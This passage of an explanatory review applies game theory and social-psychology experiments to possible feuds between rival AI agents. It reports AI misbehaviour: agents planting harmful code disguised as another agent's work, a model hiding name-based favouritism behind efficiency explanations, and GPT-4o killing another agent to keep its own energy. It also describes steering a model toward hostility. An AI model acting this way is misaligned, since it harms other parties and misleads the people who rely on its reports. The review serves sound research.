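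A second mistake might end the feud or make it worse. If A defects by mistake in round 5, both agents defect from that round until one of them makes another mistake. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points. This is true however rare the random errors are, although the decline takes longer when they are rarer.

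Forgiveness largely repairs the damage. Suppose each agent ignores a third of the other's defections, chosen at random. After A's mistake, B has a one in three chance of cooperating anyway, which returns both agents to cooperation. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of ignoring it. The long-run average is about 2.97 points with errors in 1% of moves, and still about 2.86 with errors in 5%.

B can forgive up to a third of defections without letting A profit from cheating now and then. Cheating once earns A 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If A then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 points in the next round unless B forgives it. If B forgives a fraction q of defections, A's expected loss is 3(1 − q), which equals the gain when q is one third. The biology website Frozen Evolution gives a similar figure of 30% for a generous version of tit-for-tat, which it credits to Nowak and Sigmund.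 *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) also credits them with showing that ordinary tit-for-tat does not win in the end once players make errors.

Agents at a port would probably act in turn, which makes tit-for-tat even more fragile. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which two players take turns. In this game, a single mistake leads two tit-for-tat players to defect continuously until the next mistake. The researchers compared tit-for-tat with a rule called Forgiver, which retaliates once and then offers to cooperate again, whatever the other player has done.

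In one version, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 3, and players made mistakes in 5% of moves. Over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players averaged 104.5 points each, and two Forgivers averaged 174.8. Unbroken cooperation would have given each player 200. Against a player that always tried to defect, a Forgiver lost 36.1 points and the defector gained 148.4. Defectors could not take over a population of Forgivers, because Forgivers earned more from each other than a defector earned from them.

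Forgiveness was also less successful when there was less to gain from cooperating. Zagorsky and colleagues simulated how populations using 26 strategies evolved from 10,000 random starting mixtures. When the other player gained three times what the cooperator gave up, 77% of the populations settled on a cooperative mix dominated by Forgiver. When the other player gained only twice as much as the cooperator gave up, 33% did.

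Another approach is contrition, in which a player that has defected by mistake accepts its punishment without retaliating. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod found that generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to errors, and that contrition restored cooperation even faster against those that had. Contrition requires players to know about their own mistakes, as they do in settings like the simulated nuclear crises in Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, where the side that escalates by accident knows this and its opponent does not. But contrition doesn't help if B misreads an innocent act by A, because A has no mistake to be contrite about.

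It is unclear how closely AI agents resemble these simple players. In a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Payne describes, Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when they did badly as a result. Tit-for-tat also can't explain escalation, because a player has only one way to defect and so can't respond with something worse. An agent at the port, by contrast, might respond to a cancelled booking with a lockout.

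### When each reply is bigger than the last

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. The work was slow to find readers. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, cites a book that Richardson had published himself on microfilm. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, says that his work on conflict became widely known only after his death. The central model has two equations:

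dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Richardson used x and y for the weapons of two countries, but x could equally be the number of B's bookings that A is blocking, and y the number of A's bookings that B is blocking. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. k and l measure how strongly each agent reacts to the other. a and b measure restraint, which Richardson called fatigue. The more an agent is already doing, the more the burden holds it back. g and h are standing grievances that push each agent to do more, whatever the other is doing.

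Suppose A raises its level of blocking by one unit and keeps it there. B's level will eventually settle l/b units higher. If A then responds to B, A's level will rise by k/a times that amount, so one full round multiplies the original step by kl/(ab). If ab is greater than kl, each round is smaller than the last and the levels settle, with A's at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If kl is greater than ab, each round is bigger and the levels grow without limit.

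In the table, both agents start at zero, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 0.1. Only the strength of their reactions to each other changes.

| Reaction strength (k = l) | Level at time 2 | Level at time 10 | Level at time 30 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | 1.72 | 19.1 | no limit |

The agents have the same grievances in every row. Raising the reaction strength from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the eventual conflict five times as intense, and raising it slightly more, to 1.1, makes the conflict grow without limit. Yet the last two rows are similar at time 2, so someone watching the port could easily mistake the start of runaway escalation for a quarrel that would level off.

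Above the threshold, agents can escalate without a grievance. Suppose g and h are zero and the reaction strength is 1.1. Two agents that are completely at peace will stay that way, but if A accidentally blocks B by 0.01 units, both agents' levels of aggression will pass 1 by about time 53. The difference between their levels fades quickly, so by then they will be almost identical, and comparing them would give no clue as to which agent started it.

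Adding a third firm can also cause escalation in a port that was stable with two. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose every agent has a restraint of a = 1 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Conflict between two of them would die down, because 0.6 × 0.6 is less than 1. With three, each agent reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its restraint of 1, so the conflict grows.

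The evidence for Richardson's equations is fairly weak, even for states. Richardson pointed to the rapid growth in military spending by the two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914. But as Smith explains, spending could have grown in the same way because of pressures inside each country, or because both sides were responding to a third party. Most surveys have found limited evidence of a stable relationship of the kind Richardson described. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

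In practice, the growth also can't continue forever, because A would eventually run out of bookings to block. And agents can reconsider, whereas Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### What is different about AI agents?

The most obvious difference is speed. If two tit-for-tat agents each make an error in 1% of their moves, the first error will come after about 50 rounds on average. That takes seven weeks at one round a day, but at one round a second it takes less than a minute, and the feud could be well under way before anyone at either firm noticed.

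Fast reactions are particularly risky when the agents' information is out of date. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) studies a version of Richardson's equations in which each side responds to both sides' past arms levels. In its model, a long enough delay destabilizes even a pair that would be stable without one. The longest delay that kept the pair stable was a third of what Hill had calculated earlier.

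With a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.9, their formula gives a longest safe delay of about 0.83 time units, or 50 minutes if a unit is an hour. With a longer delay, the agents overcorrect, and their levels swing more and more widely. If both agents react and restrain themselves ten times faster, ab still exceeds kl, but the longest safe delay falls to 5 minutes. A booking log that updates every half hour would then destabilise the agents, though it would have been safe at their original speed.

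Unlike people, AI systems can also be copied. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can do this easily, spreading the training costs over millions of copies, and they list correlated failures as one of the risks. Human schedulers at forty ports would vary in how suspicious they were, but forty copies of a model that underestimates how often accidents happen might all mistake the same software fault for a deliberate act on the same day.

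Copies that share notes could also mislead one another. Suppose one copy records a cancellation by B and two others repeat it in their own notes. A fourth copy might count these as three separate cancellations. Using the earlier 20% estimate, it would then put the probability that B is hostile at 88%, when the evidence supports only 31%.

Exact memory could prolong hostility or help rivals find its cause. Jervis says that for at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War, most European statesmen believed Bismarck had aggressive plans, though his main aim by then was to protect the status quo. An agent with a complete record of a rival's offences might keep such a belief even longer. But two agents stuck in a tit-for-tat feud could also use an exact record to trace it back to round 2 and see that it began with one odd move. Software doesn't tire as people do, so the restraint in Richardson's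 equations would have to come from something else, such as computing bills or an owner's limits.

People can also inspect an agent's logs in far more detail than a foreign government's deliberations. Jervis thought inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side was willing to cooperate if it expected the other to. At the port, A could use the logs to check its estimate of accidents. If bookings are also disrupted on 60% of days for ships whose owners have no rival there, A has good reason to think its 20% estimate is too low.

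This depends on the logs being available and accurate. Rival firms may not want to share them, and in Anthropic's code-migration experiment, some agents planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Jervis also warned that even perfect inspection can't guarantee that the other side won't become aggressive later. An AI agent could become aggressive overnight if its owner replaces the model or rewrites its instructions.

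## Do AI agents favour their own group because of a label or because of what they have seen?

In the feuds described so far, each agent was reacting to an event, such as a cancelled booking. But an agent might favour its own side before anything has happened, only because it knows which side it is on. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since around 1970, and researchers have recently adapted their experiments for AI agents.

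### Tajfel's minimal groups

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people discriminate between groups. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* describes a study that he and his colleagues published in 1971. Boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The researchers then assigned the boys to groups at random, but told each boy privately that his answers had put him in his group, such as the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". No boy knew who else was in his group.

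Each boy then divided money between two anonymous others, using tables that offered different pairs of payoffs. Lumen Learning explains that the two could both belong to his own group, both to the other group, or one to each. He could never give money to himself.

The boys in Tajfel's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) favoured their own group. Tajfel concluded that dividing people into groups is apparently enough to trigger discrimination, even without any earlier conflict.

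In experiments of this kind, people sometimes accept less for their own group to do better than the other one. Suppose someone prefers 7 points for an insider and 1 for an outsider to 12 for the insider and 11 for the outsider. If the insider's points count as the person's own, this choice makes sense under the spite formula only if the spite weight *s* is above one half, since 7 − *s* has to be greater than 12 − 11*s*.

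### Sixty-four agents in two groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a similar experiment with 64 AI agents in two arbitrary groups. An agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, which set the payoffs for two recipients. More for one recipient always meant less for the other, so the fairest columns were near the middle.

When both recipients came from the same group, the agents did roughly that. When one came from each group, they shifted towards the columns that favoured their own group. Wang and colleagues found this with three sets of tables, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

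The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was all human. Wang and colleagues think that models pick up favouritism from human data but also learn a norm about how to treat people, and that this norm overrides the favouritism. If so, the norm may not help much when the outsider is a rival firm's AI agent, unless the agent dealing with it also thinks about the people the rival works for.

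Like the dispute over a single berth, the experiment can't separate favouritism from hostility, because every point given to an insider left the outsider with less. The agent making the choice also lost nothing by it.

### What happens when giving has a cost?

Chen (2026) found in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that this last detail makes a large difference. In the main experiment, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. By the end, each agent had a log of about thirty events showing what it had given, what it had received and from whom.

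Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions that differed in one respect at a time. The study tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 of these small societies.

The favouritism score is the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider, so an agent that gives 6 and 2 scores 4. The label effect is how much the score rises when an agent with no history can see which group each candidate belongs to. The history effect is how much further the score rises when the agent also has the log.

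In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 6.99 | 1.91 | 3.01 | 8.04 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
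| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Among the twelve models with a large label effect in the costless task, where giving was free, the effect was typically about 6 points in that task and about 2 in the costly one. History mattered more in the costly task, adding about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It often added little in the costless task because the models already gave nearly everything to the insider based on the label alone.

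For the version in which the agent had nothing at stake, Chen also changed the instructions one phrase at a time. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, and letting the agent keep points cut it to zero. Chen's explanation is that having nothing at stake encourages a model to act out its group membership.

However, the label may matter more than these scores suggest, because an agent that keeps most of its points has few left to divide unevenly. In the test that let agents keep points, they kept about four and favoured the insider by about 2.6, so the insider got roughly 4.3 points and the outsider 1.7, which is still a big difference. Agents with a history also kept much less for themselves, at most 2.8 points on nearly every model, compared with 3.4 to 8.7 without a history. Some of the history effect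 is therefore probably due to agents being more generous overall, which leaves them more points to divide unevenly.

What agents learned in the ten rounds also affected how they treated strangers. Chen noted in the log that two newcomers had joined, one in each group, and had not yet interacted with anyone. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, a history of the original members made agents favour the newcomer from their own group. On GPT-4.1-mini, the history added about 3.5 points to this preference. At the port, a new agent from B's firm could similarly inherit the reputation of B's other agents before making any bookings.

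Two rounds of history were enough for GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-terra to reach their full history effect, while some other models were still changing after ten. The weaker models were sensitive to wording, and rewriting the task in plain prose removed the history effect on GPT-4.1-mini. On the nine stronger models that showed the effect, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried.

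### Loyalty or imitation?

An agent with a history might favour its own group because it has become attached to it, or because it is copying what it has seen others do. To find out which, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. In one script, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group.

Chen also wrote a script in which an individual's record contradicted the group's. Each group favoured its own members, but the insider the agent had to judge had always been stingy to the agent, and the outsider had always been generous. The table shows favouritism in the costly task. A negative number means the outsider got more.

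| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents' favouritism towards their own group nearly disappeared when the script had everyone split evenly, and it reversed on every model when the script had the agent's own group favour outsiders. A fixed loyalty to one's own group would have persisted when the script changed. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen.

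In the last column, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. The labels still had some effect. The models saw only the candidates' names in these decisions, and when Chen also showed their groups, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring the insider.

It is hard to tell conformity from repayment because the agents' logs recorded both how others had treated them and how others had treated each other. An agent might therefore favour its group because the group had been good to it. In a related experiment, Chen offered agents a free move to a richer group. Hardly any accepted, and those in the poor group explained that their fellow members had "consistently reciprocated my support". The difference would matter at the port, where an agent that copies its colleagues could join a feud without ever having been harmed,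 unlike one that only repays bad treatment.

### Two ways to be even-handed

GPT-6 Astra looks as fair as Claude Opus 5.5 in the first table, but it favoured its own group after seeing other agents do the same. When Astra played the ten rounds with copies of itself, it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 recorded replies. After reading a log in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. That fell to 4.96 points when the log contained only the other agents' choices, and to 0.23 when it contained only Astra's own past choices.

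Astra's fairness therefore depended on how the agents around it behaved. Each copy began with an even split, so the copies saw only even splits and kept making them. A group of Astra agents that started fresh at the port might never divide into camps, but the same agents might take sides within days if they joined a port where the firms were already feuding. For most other models, the label alone could start the division. A small initial tilt towards one's own side would enter the log, and the agents would then copy it.

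Opus 5.5 mostly did not copy favouritism, scoring only 0.83 after the same kind of log. But it did copy generosity, giving outsiders 3.23 points more than insiders when its own group had done the same. Chen calls this conformity asymmetric. It suggests that a model can respond to its surroundings without copying every habit it sees. However, Chen tested only eight societies per condition on each Claude model, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved more like Astra.

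### Persecution from outside and from within

To test whether a shared enemy binds a group together and increases favouritism, Chen added five scripted rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. The attacks did not consistently raise or lower favouritism across the fifteen OpenAI models. It rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1. Some models were already giving everything to their own side, so their favouritism couldn't increase, but that can't explain why it fell in others. Other researchers have reported hostility driven by threats, so the result may depend on what is at stake.

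Many persecuted agents tried to leave their group. When Chen added a neutral third group and made agents give up 3 of their 10 points to switch, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra agent left its persecuted group. Most of the agents that left, whatever their model, joined the neutral group rather than the persecutors.

Mistreatment by two members of the agent's own group had a much more consistent effect. On all fifteen models, agents reported feeling less attached to the group. On most models they also gave less to members who had not been directly involved, but they kept those points rather than giving them to the other group. A public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the damage better than an apology or the return of the stolen points. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the two offenders almost nothing after fifteen peaceful rounds.

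None of these allocation tasks let an agent give up its own points to destroy an outsider's. Withholding a gift is a mild form of punishment, so the tasks offer much better evidence about favouritism than about hostility.

### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Tajfel's experiments are described in many textbooks, which are very likely to be in the models' training data. A model that recognises the set-up could reproduce his result without having any tendency of its own to take sides. Chen cites a version of this objection by Barrie and Törnberg, who argue that apparently emergent behaviour in groups of language models can't be told apart from the effects of leaked training data.

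Chen replies with evidence from the script in which the agent's own group favoured the other side. Every model then favoured the other side too, whereas an agent repeating Tajfel's findings would still have favoured its own group.

This is a good answer to the charge that the agents were reciting one well-known finding. Their behaviour could still be influenced by human writing, which is also full of people going along with their group. Agents that learned to take sides from novels and newspapers could do damage at a port, so the more practical worry for anyone deploying them is whether they would behave the same way in tasks that look nothing like a psychology experiment.

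### Does a maker's name work as a label?

Rival AI systems will often come from different companies, and are unlikely to be divided into a Blue group and a Gold group. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on whether models prefer themselves and their makers. In the basic test, a model had to match words such as "wonderful" and "war" with its own name or a competitor's. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all preferred their own names in 87% to 98% of their answers.

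The preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used GPT-4o through its API, where no built-in instruction identified the model. It returned when they added one line identifying the model as ChatGPT. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, only 0.2% of its answers favoured GPT over Gemini.

The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 10% when told it was the competitor. Models even came to prefer a fictional company after Lehr and colleagues told them they were its product, which was also fictional. The preference therefore looks more like a response to an assigned identity than a judgement about the companies.

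Lehr and colleagues then asked the models for advice on job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. The models usually rated an option higher when it was linked to the AI they had been told they were. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but they were consistent enough that the linked option would come out ahead about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced this preference.

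Newer models also treat other agents differently according to their names. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) varied both the model Claude Opus 4.8 dealt with and the name given to that model. In a simulated procurement task, Opus 4.8 gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when GPT-5.5 was labelled Opus 4.8, but to a real copy of Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when the copy was labelled GPT-5.5.

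Opus 4.8 rarely mentioned this in its explanations. It usually explained sharing with an agent called Claude as maximising efficiency, and refusing an agent with another name as focusing on its own task. It had rated the two models' abilities about equally. An owner who read only the explanations could easily miss the favouritism.

Not all models favour their own family, however. Across seven settings, Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated their own families better on average, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Even for Opus 4.8, the gap was close to zero in two settings and did not replicate in a third. These results don't contradict Chen's finding that Opus 5.5 ignored group labels, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and a famous name carries associations that a label like "Blue" lacks.

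### Factions without a reason

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) set out to separate a name's associations from its use as a label. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups with a shared goal. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with about three quarters of the votes. In another, they repeatedly voted to remove a member. No agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

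The groups split into factions in all 24 experiments with visible model family names, and in none of the 12 without them. When the researchers shuffled the names, the factions mostly followed the false names rather than the real models. Factions also formed around colours. In the purely cooperative tasks, groups with visible family names succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for groups without them.

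This may still be consistent with Chen's claim that a label alone does little. The agents in these games gave up nothing by siding with their own label, and they could watch one another take sides over many rounds. They might also have used the label just to choose between otherwise similar candidates, which wouldn't require any loyalty.

Models can sometimes identify each other without a label. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that they are better at recognising models from their own family than models from others. But in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, any such recognition did not produce factions once the names were removed.

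Labels also affect whose answers an agent adopts. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group. The rate rose to 16.7% when the seven belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. When the groups were meaningless colours, the models switched to the outsiders' answer only 4.2% of the time.

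Ignoring outsiders happened to help in this experiment, because they were always wrong. At the port, the same habit could make A ignore an honest message from B explaining that a cancellation was an accident. The effect mostly disappeared when Soffer and colleagues had the models reason before answering, so it may be less of a problem for agents that think a dispute through.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, used a mathematical model to explore what could happen when agents keep talking to each other. In the model, agreement builds trust, and an agent that distrusts a speaker moves away from the speaker's opinion. A prejudiced agent adds an amount to its perceived agreement with members of its own group and subtracts the same amount for outsiders. If enough agents are prejudiced and this amount is large enough,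 trust divides along group lines. With little or no prejudice, the simulated population still splits into two hostile-looking camps, but these are unrelated to the group labels. Removing a label bias might therefore change who distrusts whom without preventing a split.

### Facing a copy of itself

Rival firms may also use the same underlying model, in which case their agents could see each other as copies instead of outsiders. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a game. Each model received 10 points per round and could contribute to a shared pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

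The effect depended on the instructions. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told the other player was itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. These differences shrank to about half a point or less after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and no longer repeated the rules or asked for reasons.

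Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at 60% to 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but never at 100%.

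The models' written reasoning was mainly about their own payoffs, not loyalty to their kind. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p, and will otherwise defect. With the payoffs used earlier for A and B, cooperating is worth 3p points on average and defecting is worth 1, so a purely selfish agent that reasons this way should cooperate whenever p is above one third. This cooperation could end as soon as a firm switched to a different model.

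Less evidence comes from settings that resemble ordinary business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents in a simulated market sent more or fewer misaligned emails to agents built on a model from the same provider. The main analysis found no clear difference. The odds of an email being misaligned were 1.12 times as high when the agents shared a provider, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 1.68. When a GPT model classified the emails instead, the odds were 1.71 times as high, which would mean that agents behaved worse towards those from their own provider.

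## Do perceived threats and competition make AI agents hostile?

Realistic conflict theory, from social psychology, holds that groups become hostile mainly because they compete for things that only one of them can have, such as land, jobs or a prize. Many AI agents favour their own side because of a label or because they have seen others do so. A threat or a contest might lead them to go further and harm the other side.

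### Robbers Cave

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, all about 11 years old, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups and kept them apart for about a week. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocket knives for the winners and nothing for the losers.

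The boys were soon trading insults, burning flags and raiding each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals didn't help, and some of the meals turned into food fights. Hostility eased after the groups faced a series of problems that neither could solve alone. For example, the staff staged a fault in the camp's water supply. They also staged a breakdown of the truck that was to fetch food, and the boys got it moving by pulling it together with their tug-of-war rope. By the end, most of them wanted to go home on the same bus.

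Later critics argued that the adults had provoked much of the hostility. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a similar study that Sherif had attempted a year earlier in New York State. Those boys had made friends before he divided them. When the staff secretly interfered with the boys' belongings so that each group would blame the other, the boys suspected the staff instead, and Sherif abandoned the study. Competition alone may therefore not be enough to make groups hostile, at least when their members already know each other.

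The same criticism applies to experiments on AI agents, because the researchers write the rules of the contest and sometimes the agents' beliefs.

### A town divided by fear

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) put 25 agents in a virtual town for three simulated days. Each agent had a home, an occupation and a personality, and decided for itself where to go and whom to talk to. The researchers divided the agents at random into two groups with no history and no distinguishing features.

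They then switched two beliefs on or off. The first was that the other group threatened the physical safety and resources of the agent's own group. The second was that the other group threatened its own group's values and traditions. They ran each of the four combinations ten times. A separate language model read the record of the agents' actions and marked those that were hateful, violent or aggressive towards the other group.

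The main analysis was a regression that predicted each agent's rate of hostile acts per hour. Compared with no threat, the threat to safety and resources alone corresponded to about 39% more hostile acts (log-scale coefficient 0.33), and the threat to values alone to about 17% more (0.16). Both threats together corresponded to about 40% more, because a negative interaction (−0.15) offset nearly all of the increase that the threat to values would have added.

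| Threats switched on | Sum of coefficients | Hostile acts, relative to no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.00 |
| Values only | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| Safety and resources only | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Both | 0.33 + 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.34 | 1.40 |

The threat to values added almost nothing once agents also feared for their safety and resources. (The table counts a threat as 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on. Counting it as −1 and 1, another common convention, would make both effects larger, but this pattern would remain.)

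Contact between the groups had a coefficient of −0.46, meaning that a one-unit rise in non-hostile contact was associated with about 37% fewer hostile acts in the next hour. We can't conclude from this that contact has a stronger effect than fear, because a unit of contact isn't comparable to switching on a threat. The researchers didn't control who met whom, so something else might have made the same agents both more sociable and less hostile. The measure also excludes contact that turned hostile.

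The town showed little sign of a feud. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, and hostility in one hour was only weakly related to hostility in the next (0.04). The agents seem to have acted more on their beliefs about the other group than in response to what it had just done.

### Who became hostile, and where

In another 160 runs, Abdurahman and colleagues varied where the groups lived and how large they were. In segregated towns, each group had its own neighbourhood, and in unequal towns, one group had 20 members and the other had five. Nobody told the agents about either arrangement.

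Segregation reduced hostile acts overall, with a coefficient of −0.95 when the researchers analysed each town as a whole. That may be partly because agents who rarely meet have fewer chances to clash. But for majority groups, a further coefficient of 1.03 cancelled out this reduction, so hostility in segregated towns came mostly from the larger group. The estimates for individual agents were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant, so this result is less certain than the effect of threat.

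If this finding holds up, segregation could be a poor way to protect a small firm's agents from a large firm's. It would also reduce the peaceful contact that was associated with less hostility.

### Beliefs that evidence could not change

Abdurahman and colleagues gave the agents in the town the belief that the other group was dangerous. They kept adding it to what each agent perceived and remembered, so it was always present when the agent planned, acted or spoke. The experiment therefore can't show how agents would come to feel threatened on their own, only what they do once they feel that way. In Chen's experiments, by contrast, much of the favouritism came from a record of what other agents had done.

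The "no threat" condition wasn't neutral either, because agents in it received statements saying that they did not feel threatened. The experiment therefore compared constant alarm with constant reassurance. Alarming an agent that had no view on whether it was threatened might have a smaller effect.

Still, an owner could easily create something like the alarmed condition. Suppose a shipping firm writes in its port agent's standing instructions that the rival firm is trying to drive it out of business. The agent would see that sentence every time it made a decision, however well the rival's agent behaved. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a friendly gesture could lower an agent's suspicion. Such a gesture may have less effect when the owner's warning is repeated at every step, although in the town, peaceful contact was associated with less hostility even under constant threat.

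### A hostile direction inside the model

Abdurahman and colleagues also looked for hostility in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. They gave it 20 short scenes in which an agent meets a member of the other group, and instructed it to respond either with hostility or calmly. GPT-4o, acting as a rater, weeded out responses that didn't fit the instruction. The researchers then averaged the activations for each kind of response and took the difference:

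v = average activation when hostile − average activation when calm

The result is a direction, v, in the space of possible activations. To steer the model, the researchers scaled v to a standard length and added a multiple of it to the activations h in some of the upper layers, giving h + αv. Subtracting it steered the model the other way.

They tested the steering on 20 new scenes with no instruction to be hostile and no mention of a threat. GPT-4o rated the responses for hostility on a five-point scale. The average was 1.63 without steering, 4.44 with steering towards hostility and 1.40 with steering away from it. So steering the model along this direction causes it to write hostile text.

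It is less clear that the threats in the town worked through this direction. The statements about threats moved the model's activations towards it, but steering with directions taken from those statements raised hostility only modestly. The threat to values also had a slightly larger effect than the threat to safety and resources, the reverse of what happened in the town. The researchers suggest that this kind of steering can carry over details from the original statements and make the scene given to the model less clear.

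### When only one agent can survive

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) created a real shortage instead of telling agents to fear one. Their agents lived on a grid, used energy with every step and died when it ran out. The instructions described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the grid held no more. Each could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had.

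GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, too few to estimate the rates precisely.

When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The drops are surprising, since a game might be expected to make killing easier to excuse, but with so few trials they could be partly chance.

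One agent messaged its victim before attacking: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." It had reasoned that taking the other agent's energy might be the only way to stay alive. This lethal behaviour only partly fits realistic conflict theory, which predicts that competition will cause dislike. The agent responded to scarcity with violence but showed no sign of spite.

### Debating to survive

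Owners can also impose competition through instructions. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates between AI agents with debates that the instructions described as a zero-sum game, in which only one agent could win and the loser would get nothing and be removed from the platform. The instructions still told agents to put the task first.

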